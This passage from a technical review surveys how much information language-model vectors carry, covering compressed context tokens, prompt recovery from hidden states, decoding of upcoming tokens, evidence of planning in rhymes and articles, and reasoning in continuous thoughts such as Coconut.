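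They then checked whether the details were missing from the gist tokens or just hard for the model to use. They trained a separate decoder to reproduce the tokens that each gist token stood for. A full Llama model used as the decoder recovered 77.3% of tokens at fourfold compression, 39.9% at eightfold and 10.0% at 32-fold. At fourfold compression, each gist token had 65,536 numbers in which to store four tokens, which amount to at most 68 bits. The decoder trained for only 2,000 steps, so a better one might have recovered more.

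A larger encoder can preserve facts less accurately. *When Less is More* (2026) compares 27 compressors, built from nine models of 0.6 to 90 billion weights at compression ratios of 4, 16 and 64. Larger encoders reached lower training loss, and the largest usually matched or beat the small ones on BLEU. The study tested whether facts survived by using passages with false statements, such as "Einstein was born in France", and asking about the altered fact. At 16-fold compression, a 3-billion-weight Llama encoder preserved the altered fact 82% of the time, and the 90-billion-weight one 65%. On questions about relations, such as who did what to whom, the scores were 83% and 60%.

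In one example, a large encoder turned a "blue-banded bee" into a honey bee. The mistake is fluent and plausible, so it hardly affects an overlap score. The shared codebook in the models' weights replaced the message with something more common.

Whether a compressed vector is good enough also depends on the question. In *Detecting Overflow in Compressed Token Representations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Belikova, Rozhevskii and colleagues (2026) studied xRAG, which represents each retrieved passage with a single vector. They define "overflow" as a case where the model answers correctly from the full passage but wrongly from the vector, and they trained small classifiers to predict it. They measured how often a randomly chosen failure gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5. Statistics of the vector alone, such as how evenly its values are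 spread, scored between 0.53 and 0.57. Classifiers given both the passage's vector and the question averaged 0.72, which is still not good enough to rely on.

The review *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) gives a general reason for this. A compressor that runs without the question as input has to select in advance which information to drop, and answering a later question may require what was dropped. Users may not notice the loss. *LatentPress* (2026) lists six kinds of failure that appear as compression increases, including blank output, repetition and refusals to answer. Five affect the form of the answer and are easy to spot. The sixth is a well-formed answer with the wrong fact, which the paper attributes to a real loss of information.

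### Why trained encoders fall short of optimized vectors

Kuratov and colleagues describe a gap of two orders of magnitude between trained encoders, at roughly 10 tokens per vector, and crammed vectors, at about 1,500. The comparison is a little unfair to the encoders, because the larger figure comes from one 8-billion-weight model and Liu and Qiu have since compressed well over 10 tokens into each vector, if small errors are acceptable. Bits are a better basis for comparison. Ge and colleagues' perplexities suggest that their decoder needs about 3.3 bits per token for ordinary text, so 512 tokens in 128 slots come to about 13 bits per slot. The table entry for Liu and Qiu's system is based on an assumed 3 bits per token, close to the figure for books in the cramming experiments.

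| Source of the vector | Text tokens per vector | Bits per vector |
|---|---|---|
| In-context autoencoder | 4 | about 13 |
| Liu and Qiu's encoder | 39 | about 120 |
| Crammed vector, Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 2,120 |
| Crammed vector, Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 4,866 |

On ordinary text, each of the in-context autoencoder's slots thus holds fewer bits than one arbitrary token, but a slot can hold somewhat more. On random tokens, the decoder's cross-entropy was 4.55 nats, or 6.6 bits per token. If Ge and colleagues drew the tokens uniformly from Llama's vocabulary, each token carried about 15 bits, so the slots supplied about 8.4 bits per token, or 34 bits per slot. All 128 slots together then held about 4,300 bits, roughly as many as cramming stores in one vector of the same width.

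Liu and Qiu's encoder narrows the gap considerably, but crammed vectors for Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model than their decoder, still hold about 13 times as many tokens as the encoder's vectors, or 18 times as many bits. Compared with the in-context autoencoder, whose decoder was frozen, Liu and Qiu trained theirs, so it could adapt to the encoder's code. That may explain some of the improvement, but the models, data and length of training also differed, and no experiment separates their effects.

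Of the several plausible explanations for the remaining gap, researchers have tested the training objective most directly. Most of these compressors learn to support later predictions, which rarely depend on exact wording. Deng and colleagues gave their best design a second objective, which required a small decoder to rebuild the original tokens from each gist token. This raised synthetic recall from 40.6 to 62.0 at fourfold compression, but only from 11.9 to 13.1 at 32-fold. So the training objective explains part of the gap at low compression ratios and very little at high ones.

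The study also tested where the special tokens go and what they pass on. With gist tokens at the end of each segment, the recall score was 11.2 when they passed on single vectors and 14.2 when they passed on keys and values. Spreading the tokens through the text raised it to 40.6. Placement therefore mattered much more than the amount of storage. With the tokens at the end, going from 32-fold to fourfold compression provided eight times as many tokens but raised recall only from 12.2 to 14.2, because the model hadn't learned to use the extra tokens.

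An encoder also has to work for texts it has never seen. The closest test is the progressive cramming experiment, in which Tarasov and colleagues found that a mapping fitted to one set of texts barely worked on others. They also compared the paths the search took for pairs of texts with the same first 64 tokens. The paths coincided for those tokens and then separated at once, even if the only change was to put the rest in lower case. An encoder generalizes most easily when similar texts have similar vectors, and the search apparently doesn't produce such a code. This is evidence that it is hard for an encoder to learn to predict crammed vectors, but an encoder might still be able to learn some other dense code.

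Another likely cause is that an encoder's output is never exactly right, so its code has to tolerate errors. Protecting crammed vectors against rounding errors alone roughly halved their capacity. An encoder's errors are presumably much larger, so tolerating them could reduce capacity by far more than half. Nobody has measured this reduction by cramming vectors under noise as large as a trained encoder's errors.

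It is still untested whether encoders store less than crammed vectors because they work in a single pass, without feedback from the receiver. A simple experiment would start the search from an encoder's output and count the steps needed to reach a crammed vector's capacity. If a handful were enough, the encoder would already be close, and the missing feedback would be the main problem. Needing thousands would mean that the encoder uses a different kind of code.

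Some of the gap may also reflect how much training the compressors received. *Know Your Limits* (2025) trained small autoencoders that passed a vector of 512 numbers through a bottleneck of 128. Even this mild restriction made them inefficient to train, with much higher loss than autoencoders without it. If current encoders are undertrained, their figures would understate what a model could learn to write in one pass.

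## What ordinary hidden states hold of past and future text

An ordinary language model is trained to predict the next token, not to store text in its activation vectors. Any other information its hidden states hold about the text is there because it helps with some prediction or arises as a by-product. Researchers have still recovered entire prompts from these states, and have read out some words before the model wrote them.

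### Why different prompts give different states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost never end in identical hidden states in a standard transformer, if the arithmetic is exact. For any two different prompts, the top-layer vectors at the last token differ with probability one, where the probability is over the random weights that the model has before training. This holds even though parts of a transformer discard information. Normalization, for example, rescales vectors to a standard size, so a vector and its double come out practically the same.

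The proof treats the squared distance between the two vectors as a function of the weights. Because the model is composed of additions, multiplications, exponentials and other real-analytic operations, this function is also real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area. So it's enough to find one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different vectors. If the prompts differ in their last token, weights that pass the embedding straight through will do this. If they differ earlier, an attention head can attend almost entirely to the first mismatch. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of making the two vectors equal. There are finitely many pairs of prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all of them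 together.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that training does not move the weights into the set where vectors coincide, because a step of gradient descent cannot shrink a region with volume into a set without any. They assume a smooth activation function, a finite number of training steps, and step sizes between 0 and 1. An engineer could still make two vectors coincide on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

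To check the theorem in practice, Nikolaou and colleagues searched for collisions in six models, counting two vectors as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other sources, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two vectors was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave over 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collisions.

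### Recovering the prompt

The theorem implies that the last vector alone identifies the prompt, but it doesn't give a practical way to find it. An exhaustive search for a 20-token GPT-2 prompt would have to cover about 10⁹⁴ candidates. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, avoids this by using the hidden states at every position of one layer, not just the last one, along with the model's weights.

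The state at position 1 depends only on the first token. SIPIT runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It keeps this token, tries candidates for position 2, and continues to the end of the prompt. With a vocabulary of |V| tokens, recovering a prompt of T tokens takes at most T·|V| trials, and SIPIT usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

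SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidate tokens in random order took over an hour. SIPIT also recovered 50 ten-token prompts from Llama-3.1-8B with its weights rounded to 4 bits, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

SIPIT's task is much easier than recovering a whole text from one vector. When it reaches a position, it has already recovered all the earlier tokens, so it only needs the state there to identify one more. For GPT-2 that takes at most 15.6 bits, and the state has 768 numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. They conclude that a company storing or transmitting hidden states is effectively handling its users' text. That follows if someone can obtain the states at all positions, as when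 a phone runs the first few layers and sends the results to a server, but their experiments don't show it for a single vector.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a different search that also used the top-layer states at every position. For each position, they optimized a continuous vector in place of the token embedding to make GPT-2 produce the target state. They then tried the tokens whose embeddings were nearest to that vector and kept the first that reproduced the state. This recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with up to 1,000 optimization steps and 2,000 candidates per token, and 97.5% with up to 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates.

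Most errors involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. The right token was usually not far down the list, so the information was present and the search had stopped too early. In a direct comparison, SIPIT recovered all the prompts and was at least 27 times as fast. But the slower method's failures are easy to detect, because a wrong token leaves a mismatch with the target state. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch is about ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct recovery, so an eavesdropper could tell whether a recovered prompt was right without seeing the original.

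### Why injectivity is not capacity

An injective function never gives two different inputs the same output, but injectivity doesn't set a minimum distance between outputs. Suppose the states for two prompts are 0.001 apart. If noise shifts each state by 0.01 along the line between them, a receiver can't reliably tell which prompt a state came from. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT is guaranteed to recover the prompt if the error at each position is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidate states there.

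Rounding has a similar effect. If two vectors are 0.001 apart and the difference is spread evenly over 4,096 entries, each entry differs by about 0.000016. In bfloat16, neighbouring values near 0.01 are 0.00006 apart, so rounding would erase many of these differences. The tests with 4-bit weights don't address this problem, because coarser weights change the function the model computes, but the software can still store the activations at higher precision.

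Llama-3.1-8B accepts prompts of over 100,000 tokens, but its vectors, stored at finite precision, have too few possible values to tell apart even all possible prompts of 3,863 tokens. Some prompts must therefore produce exactly the same stored vector. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes exact real numbers, and billions of comparisons could easily miss such pairs.

Nikolaou and colleagues also argue that if a probe fails to find something about the prompt, the information must still be in the state. For exact states, this is true of mutual information, but usable information can be missing, because a later layer has to extract information with a few matrix multiplications and can't search through 10⁹⁴ prompts.

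### How much the states vary

The entropy of the hidden states better indicates how much they hold at a realistic resolution. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated this entropy for Llama-3.2-1B in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They ran the model on 262,144 texts and collected the states at tokens 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to 1,024. For each layer and position, they trained an autoencoder to convert the vectors into strings of bits and rebuild them from those strings. Training rewarded accurate rebuilding and penalized bits that varied unnecessarily or together.

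The entropy estimate for a layer and position is the sum of the entropies of the individual bits. It rose with the length of the preceding text and then levelled off. Deeper layers had higher entropy and levelled off later. Cho and colleagues interpret the plateau as a fixed bandwidth, which gives each layer an implicit context window. In their view, new information displaces or distorts some of the old once the window is full.

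Adding the entropies is valid only if the bits are independent. The training penalty discourages correlation between pairs of bits, but three bits can be uncorrelated in pairs and still depend on one another, for example if the third records whether the first two match. Any dependence makes the sum too high. The estimate relies heavily on independence because a sample of 262,144 texts can by itself reveal at most 18 bits of variety, and anything above that is an extrapolation. The estimate also leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild, which pushes it lower. The formula printed in the paper omits the share of each bit's entropy that comes from the zeros, but this may be only a slip in the text, because the method gave the right answers on synthetic vectors with known entropy.

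The plateau is compatible with injectivity. If each token adds about 3 bits of information, a text of 1,024 tokens contains about 3,000 bits, and longer texts contain more. A text's last state can still differ from the last state of every other text, but the differences may be too small for the autoencoder to capture.

The plateau also may not be the most a vector could hold. Kuratov and colleagues found vectors that supplied this same model with over 2,000 bits of a text, though these were inputs, not states the model had computed. The information in a state may level off because more detail about distant text would not be useful to the model. Another result from Cho and colleagues fits this explanation. They had the model classify film-review snippets after varying numbers of worked examples. Adding examples made the prompt longer but lowered the entropy of the last state. They conclude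 that the examples help by removing information irrelevant to the task.

### Reading the next few tokens

A hidden state also contains information about future text, at least about the next token. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how far past the next token this information extends in a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers.

They first trained linear models to predict later tokens from the state, either directly or by predicting the top-layer state at a later position. They then copied the state into a run of GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". If a state from "Madison Square Garden is located in" makes the model continue with "New York City", the state must have carried that information. Last, they replaced the unrelated prompt with a soft prompt, which consisted of ten vectors trained, with the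 model's weights fixed, to make the model predict later tokens from the transplanted state.

The soft prompt worked best. With states from the middle layers, it predicted the token after next with over 48% accuracy, measured against GPT-J's own output. A bigram model, which guesses each token from the one before it, scored 20.1%, so token pairs alone are enough to reach over 40% of the soft prompt's accuracy. The linear models also beat the bigram model, but by much less than the soft prompt did.

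Two features of the experiment make the 48% accuracy higher than it would be on arbitrary text. Pal and colleagues used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable passages. With the soft prompt, the model also saw the true next token when it predicted the token after that. Accuracy rose from 26% when the model's confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%, so much of the text the method recovered was highly predictable.

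Newer models show the same limit. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes to predict upcoming tokens in ordinary text, using models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies. The training set had 1,000 text samples, so probes trained on more data might predict somewhat further ahead.

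### When future text is only predictable

A successful prediction doesn't show that the model has stored a plan. Let X be the prompt, h the hidden state at its end, and Y the continuation. The model computes h from X, and Y depends on X and on random draws that the software makes later. The state therefore can't have more information about the continuation than the prompt does:

I(h;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

If h determines X, as the injectivity theorem implies, the two sides are equal. The state then contains everything that anyone could infer about the continuation from the prompt, whether or not the model has computed any of it. For example, a state that encodes "the capital of France is" also determines the likely answer, even if the model hasn't computed it yet. A sufficiently powerful probe could recover the prompt and compute the answer itself. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a state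 that contains a plan from one that only records the past.

Simple probes reduce this problem but don't remove it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but the task requires no planning. They define planning more strictly, with two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word or concept causes the model to write it. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that prepare for that word or concept.

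The table gives the results that each explanation predicts for three interventions.

| Intervention | If the model uses a stored plan | If the future is only predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the state with one from another prompt, but leave the rest of the context alone | The later content switches to that of the other prompt | The later content mostly stays the same, because the model works it out from the remaining context |
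| Alter the suspected plan and examine the words before its target | These words change to lead up to the new target | These words don't fit the new target any better |
| Train the model so that errors on later tokens can't shape earlier states | Predictions of later tokens get worse | Predictions hardly change |

The first test works only if the replaced state isn't the original source of the information. If the model has to rhyme with "night", changing the state at the word "night" may only change what the model has read. The third test is broader than the other two because it detects any preparation for later positions, even preparation that doesn't involve a particular future word.

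### Probes for whole responses and paragraphs

Hanna and Ameisen describe a 2025 study in which Dong and colleagues trained probes on the state at the end of a prompt to predict properties of the coming response, and took successful prediction as evidence of planning. To test that inference, Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. They then trained a small neural network on the state at the prompt's last token to predict which of the four most common animals the model would choose. For Llama-3-8B, the probe's F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first.

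They then replaced the last token's activations at all layers with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and to any different animal in fewer than 30%. The information the probe found therefore mostly didn't determine the choice. The sentences also showed little sign of preparation. One mentions "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives would fit many other animals.

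This doesn't prove that the choice was still open when the model began to write. The replacement left the rest of the prompt in the cache, so the model could have derived the same animal from it again or stored the choice at several positions. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that changing a plan made up of several features would require changing all of them. The experiment does show that an overseer who reads the animal from the last state can't assume that editing this state will change the story.

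Nicky Pochinkov's *ParaScopes* (2025) tries to decode further ahead, to the topic of the next paragraph. Hanna and Ameisen explain that it takes the residual stream of a model about to begin that paragraph and has a language model put the state into words. They object that this work also counts successful decoding as planning. The prompt and the previous paragraphs usually make the next topic fairly predictable, so decoding it doesn't show whether the model uses a stored outline.

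### Preparing for later tokens during training

Training can lead a model to prepare for later tokens. Later positions read earlier states through attention, so an error at token 50 also corrects how the model computes the states at tokens 1 to 49. The model could learn to compute something at token 20 that is useless for token 21 but helps with token 50. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call this pre-caching in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* Their alternative explanation, breadcrumbs, is that the features most useful for the next token also happen to be useful later.

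Their test used myopic training, which prevents errors in later predictions from changing how the model learns to compute earlier states. The model can still read earlier states, but it isn't trained to make them useful for later predictions. They first tried this on an artificial task in which the model sometimes had to apply a complicated function to each of the last ten inputs and output the sum. This is much easier if the model computes the function once per input and saves the result than if it computes all ten values at the end. Ordinary transformers learned to save the results and had errors close to zero, while myopic ones did little better than a model that always outputs zero.

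The difference was small for ordinary text. GPT-2 had a cross-entropy of 3.28 nats per token after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training, a gap of about 0.17 bits. A version that couldn't attend to earlier tokens scored 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of attending to earlier tokens, which suggests that breadcrumbs account for most of that benefit. The gap grew with model size in tests on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights. Wu and colleagues started those tests from models that had already been trained in the ordinary way, so the tests don't show how large the gap would be with myopic training from the beginning.

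Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap. They trained very small models on children's stories, and myopic training raised the cross-entropy from 2.53 to 3.29 nats per token, an increase of about 1.1 bits. Part of the difference from Wu and colleagues' result may come from the method. As Rofin and colleagues describe it, their version also stops later errors from training the weights that turn earlier states into keys and values, which Wu and colleagues allow.

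In these small models, syntactic features such as parts of speech developed about equally well with either kind of training. A feature that tracked the position within the story depended more on pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues also give another reason a state can contain information that the next prediction doesn't need. The model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns because it's useful at one position may also appear at others where it isn't.

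They then asked whether pre-caching explains why researchers can decode future tokens. They removed each feature of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B at one position and compared the effects on the next prediction and on later ones. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens further ahead. The maps relied less on the features that mainly affected later predictions, so the features that make upcoming tokens decodable are mostly those the model needs for its next token anyway. Features with an unusually large or small share of their effect on later predictions were often related to code and other formal text. Pre-caching may therefore consist largely of intermediate results about text the model has already read, such as the structure of a program, rather than words it is about to write.

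### Planned rhymes

Rhyming couplets provide a clearer test because the end of the first line restricts a word that comes several tokens later. The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found components representing "rabbit" in the state at the line break, before the second line began. When they suppressed these components, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The rhyme and the words leading up to it changed, which meets both conditions for planning. When the researchers instead added a component for "green", they could make the model end the line with that word, although it didn't rhyme.

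Those examples were few and came from one closed model. Maar and colleagues tried a simpler intervention on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged the states at the end of many first lines with one rhyme sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added a multiple of the difference to the state at a single position. In one example, Gemma 2 9B without steering followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering changed the rhyme in models of all sizes, usually about as reliably as the models rhymed without it.

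Researchers tested for backward planning by deleting the first line of a couplet and the final word of the second, then having the model complete the second line again. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than expected by chance, so the remaining words in the second line favoured that rhyme. However, this doesn't necessarily require a plan. A first line about fright may lead to a second line about darkness, which would make "night" a natural ending even without the rhyme.

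Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in the models they tested. But for each model and pair of rhymes, they chose the position where steering worked best, which could be the last word of the first line. That word contains the rhyme sound whether or not the model plans. Ma and Rui tested the last word and the line break separately, replacing the state at each with the one from a couplet with a different rhyme.

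Probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family, even though the rhyming word was eight tokens away on average. Replacing the hidden state at the line break had a large effect only in Gemma-3-27B, where the new rhyme appeared in up to 63% of completions. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 48% to 78%, because the main test covered just five pairs of prompts. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B didn't use the rhyme that probes could read at the line break, since replacing the state there had almost no effect at any layer. Replacing the state at the last word worked throughout.

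Ma and Rui traced the difference to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 of Gemma-3-27B, which copy rhyme information from the last word to the line break. When they changed only what these heads copied between those two positions, the new rhyme appeared in 57% of completions. Changing one head at a time had no measurable effect.

Hanna and Ameisen found out how a model can rhyme without planning the line in advance. They used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but approximate what an MLP computes. In Qwen3 models, features at the end of the first line represent its final sounds. These features have little influence on most of the second line. Near the end of that line, other features that signal a line ending make the model attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyme information, which has stayed in the key-value cache.

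When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the sound features, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is fair evidence of forward planning, since these models rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without intervention. But the words a model wrote while steered made the new rhyme no more likely than its original words did. Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in couplets, though Qwen3-14B occasionally prepared a short phrase such as "in the night".

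### Plans over one or two words

Backward planning was clearer over shorter distances. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the article depends on the noun that follows. The 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote "an" when the noun required it, as with "accountant", while the two smallest models always wrote "a". In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Switching these features off made the correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely when the model had failed.

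The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers prevented the noun features from influencing other features, so the noun features act mostly through other features that promote the right article, rather than by directly adding to the score for "an". A second task gave similar results. The model had to subtract the animals that had left and then write "there is 1" or "there are 2". Small models got the number right but still produced phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

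These plans contain few bits. Choosing between "a" and "an" takes at most 1 bit, and choosing one of the ten rhyme sounds that Maar and colleagues used takes 3.3 bits. Specifying a particular word can take more, up to about 17 bits for a single token. These figures are far below the thousands of bits that optimized vectors supply, but they reflect the tasks that researchers chose, and nobody has shown that they are upper limits. The strongest causal evidence so far is for single words or sounds, not for whole sentences held in one state.

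The open models in the planning experiments have at most 70 billion weights, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, so more recent large models may plan further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the training method also matters. During ordinary pretraining, the model always receives the correct previous tokens, even if it would have chosen a bad one, so training rarely penalizes it for failing to prepare. In reinforcement learning, it continues from its own output, including any bad tokens it chose earlier. Hanna and Ameisen expect this to increase the pressure to plan, but they didn't test it.

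## Information carried by continuous thoughts and by vectors sent between models

The hidden states in those planning experiments came from models that reason in text. Other researchers train models to do part of their reasoning in vectors, or connect two models so that one receives the other's vectors as input. Storing useful results in a vector can help these models perform their tasks, and experimenters can test whether they do it.

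### How Coconut works

Many methods for reasoning in vectors start from Coconut (chain of continuous thought), which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. At each reasoning step, a Coconut model feeds its top-layer vector back in at the bottom layer, where a word's embedding would normally go, instead of picking a token (Kshirsagar, 2026, *The Weight of Silence*). After a set number of these continuous thoughts, the model returns to writing tokens.

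This removes the limit of about 17 bits on what passes from the top layer to the bottom. Each thought also gets its own keys and values at every layer, so later positions can attend to it as they would to a token.

A model trained only on text has never received continuous thoughts as input, so Coconut introduces them in stages. Chen and colleagues give an example from their training data. A company has 600 employees, of whom 30% got a promotion and 10% got a bonus, and the problem is to find how many got neither. The written solution has four steps: 600 × 30/100 = 180, 600 × 10/100 = 60, 180 + 60 = 240, and 600 − 240 = 360. The model first learns to write all four. In stage 1, one or more continuous thoughts replace the first step, and the model learns to write the other three steps and the answer. In stage 2, thoughts replace the first two steps, and so on until the model writes only the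 answer.

Nobody specifies what a thought should contain, but to write "180 + 60 = 240" reliably, the model must have worked out the 180 somewhere. Because the chain of thoughts involves no random choices, backpropagation can trace an error in a written step back through the earlier thoughts and adjust the weights that produced them.

### Looped models

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, define a looped transformer as one that runs its layers over the whole sequence, then runs the same layers again on the resulting vectors. Each loop updates the vector at every position and keeps the sequence the same length, whereas Coconut adds a position for each thought without changing the earlier ones.

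Unlike Coconut, looping alone doesn't carry the top layer's result to the bottom layer at the next position. But both methods let a model do more serial computation between readable tokens.

### The room in a chain of thoughts

The earlier formulas give a maximum of N·log₂|V| bits for N written tokens, and T·g·d·B bits for T steps of g vectors, where d is the model's width and B is the number of reliable bits per entry. Chen and colleagues ran most of their experiments on GPT-2, which has a width of 768 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, or 15.6 bits per token. A written solution of 40 tokens can therefore carry at most about 625 bits. Six continuous thoughts have 4,608 entries in total, so they would need about 0.14 bits per entry to match that. At 0.75 bits per entry, the average upper limit for GPT-2 from Murphy's noise experiment, six thoughts could carry about 3,500 bits.

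Researchers often quote much larger ratios. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about 15 bits for a token and 40,000 bits for a hidden state. The second figure equals the storage capacity of 2,500 16-bit entries, so it appears to be another upper limit set by the number format.

Chen and colleagues define these limits in terms of information about the reasoning beyond what the question provides, which complicates applying them to Coconut. Coconut computes its thoughts without random draws. The question and the weights fully determine them, so in terms of mutual information, the thoughts can't add anything to the question. The same is true of a written chain if the model always picks the most probable token. Coconut's thoughts can still add usable information, because a thought may contain the result of a calculation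 that the remaining layers could not have finished by themselves. The bandwidth formula limits how many different results a thought could encode, and a model may encode far fewer.

### Training thoughts to carry reasoning

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 386,000 grade-school arithmetic problems and varied how they supervised its continuous thoughts. In the simplest version, the model produced six thoughts and was trained only on its final answer. It did no better than when it answered immediately.

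| Training method | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer immediately, no intermediate steps | 18.7% |
| Six thoughts, trained on answers alone | 18.3% |
| Staged training, thoughts pulled towards the step's average embedding | 23.2% |
| Staged training, one thought per step | 31.2% |
| Staged training, one thought per step, plus a decoder that reconstructs the step | 34.9% |
| The same with two thoughts per step | 39.1% |
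| Written steps | 43.1% |

To find out why training on answers alone wasn't enough, Chen and colleagues measured how strongly the training signal reached each thought. Most of it reached the first thought, and the other five received very little. They think the model found a shortcut that relied on the early thoughts and left the later ones unused. A larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, also gained little from thoughts trained on answers alone. It reached 33.8% with them, 33.0% with no intermediate steps and 60.2% with written steps.

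Staged training helps because the newest thought is immediately useful for producing the written steps that remain. Staged training also depended on resetting the optimizer at the start of each stage, which clears its running average of past adjustments. Without the reset, accuracy peaked at 24.7% instead of 31.2%.

The most successful addition was a second network that had to reconstruct each written step from the thought that replaced it. Pulling the thought towards the average of the step's token embeddings hurt performance, partly because an average discards word order. But when Chen and colleagues gave the model the exact averages, it reached 41.2%, so most of the loss probably came from the model not producing them accurately enough.

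These results are more likely due to the models not having learned to use a single vector efficiently than to a vector's limited capacity. A step of a dozen tokens carries at most about 190 bits, and Pythia-160M, which has the same width as GPT-2, could decode 396 bits of a book from one optimized vector. Yet giving each step two vectors raised accuracy by four percentage points.

Continuous thoughts sometimes outperform written reasoning. On ProntoQA, a test of chained logical deductions, staged training with continuous thoughts reached 97.4%, compared with 80.8% for written reasoning. Continuous thoughts trained on answers alone scored 78.6%, the same as no reasoning.

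### Measuring what a thought contains

Chen and colleagues built a probe to measure what a thought contains, because accuracy doesn't show this. They froze each trained model, collected its thoughts, and trained a separate GPT-2 to write out the corresponding reasoning step from each thought alone. The probe's loss is its average cross-entropy per token.

This gives a lower bound on the information in the thought. Let L be the thought and S the written step. Their mutual information is H(S) − H(S|L). Since cross-entropy is never lower than entropy, the probe's expected loss is at least H(S|L), and therefore

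I(L;S) ≥ H(S) − probe loss

If a step has an entropy of 40 bits and the probe's total loss on it is 15 bits, the thought carries at least 25 bits about the step. It might carry more that a better probe could extract, and it might also carry information about something other than the written step, which this probe doesn't measure. The bound holds only if the loss is measured on new examples, since a probe could memorize the ones it trained on.

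Chen and colleagues compare probe losses without converting them into bits. With a small transformer as the probe, the loss was 0.375 for the model trained with a reconstruction decoder, 0.722 for staged training alone and 0.824 for training on answers alone. A simpler probe, a two-layer network without attention, had losses of 1.310, 1.755 and 1.861 on the same vectors. Both probes ranked the models in the same order, but the transformer recovered more information from each model's vectors. The comparison favours the model with the reconstruction decoder, because its training rewarded it for almost exactly the task the probe performs.

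The paper's results don't quite fit its conclusion that reasoning accuracy is strictly limited by the information the probe can recover. The staged model whose thoughts were pulled towards average embeddings had the highest probe loss, 1.097, yet it solved 23.2% of the problems, more than any model trained on answers alone. Adding a reconstruction decoder to answers-only training put more of the reasoning step into the model's thoughts, lowering the probe loss from 0.824 to 0.775, but accuracy stayed at 18.2%.

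The probe's loss also rose from the first thought to the sixth in every model. Chen and colleagues interpret this as information decaying along the chain, because each thought is computed from the previous one and small errors accumulate. The reconstruction decoder slowed the decay. Their explanation is plausible and fits the earlier argument that vectors lack the error correction that tokens provide. But part of the rise could occur because later steps are harder to predict. Their H(S) would then be higher, and the probe's loss would increase even if the thoughts carried just as much information.

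### Several search paths in one thought

Continuous thoughts are attractive in theory mainly because one vector can represent several possible next steps. Suppose a model has to work out whether a route connects two cities. If it reasons in text, it names one city at a time and may have to backtrack. A continuous thought could instead be the sum of the directions for all the cities reached so far. Attention could then look up the roads out of all of them together, and the next thought would include every city one road further on. Xu and Sato cite proofs by Zhu and colleagues and by Gozeten and colleagues that Coconut can explore several candidate paths at once in problems of this kind.

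Such a thought would need to carry more information than a token, but not an enormous amount. Recording which 30 of 1,000 cities the search has reached takes about 190 bits, compared with about 10 bits to name one city. The limits on superposition still apply as the set of cities grows.

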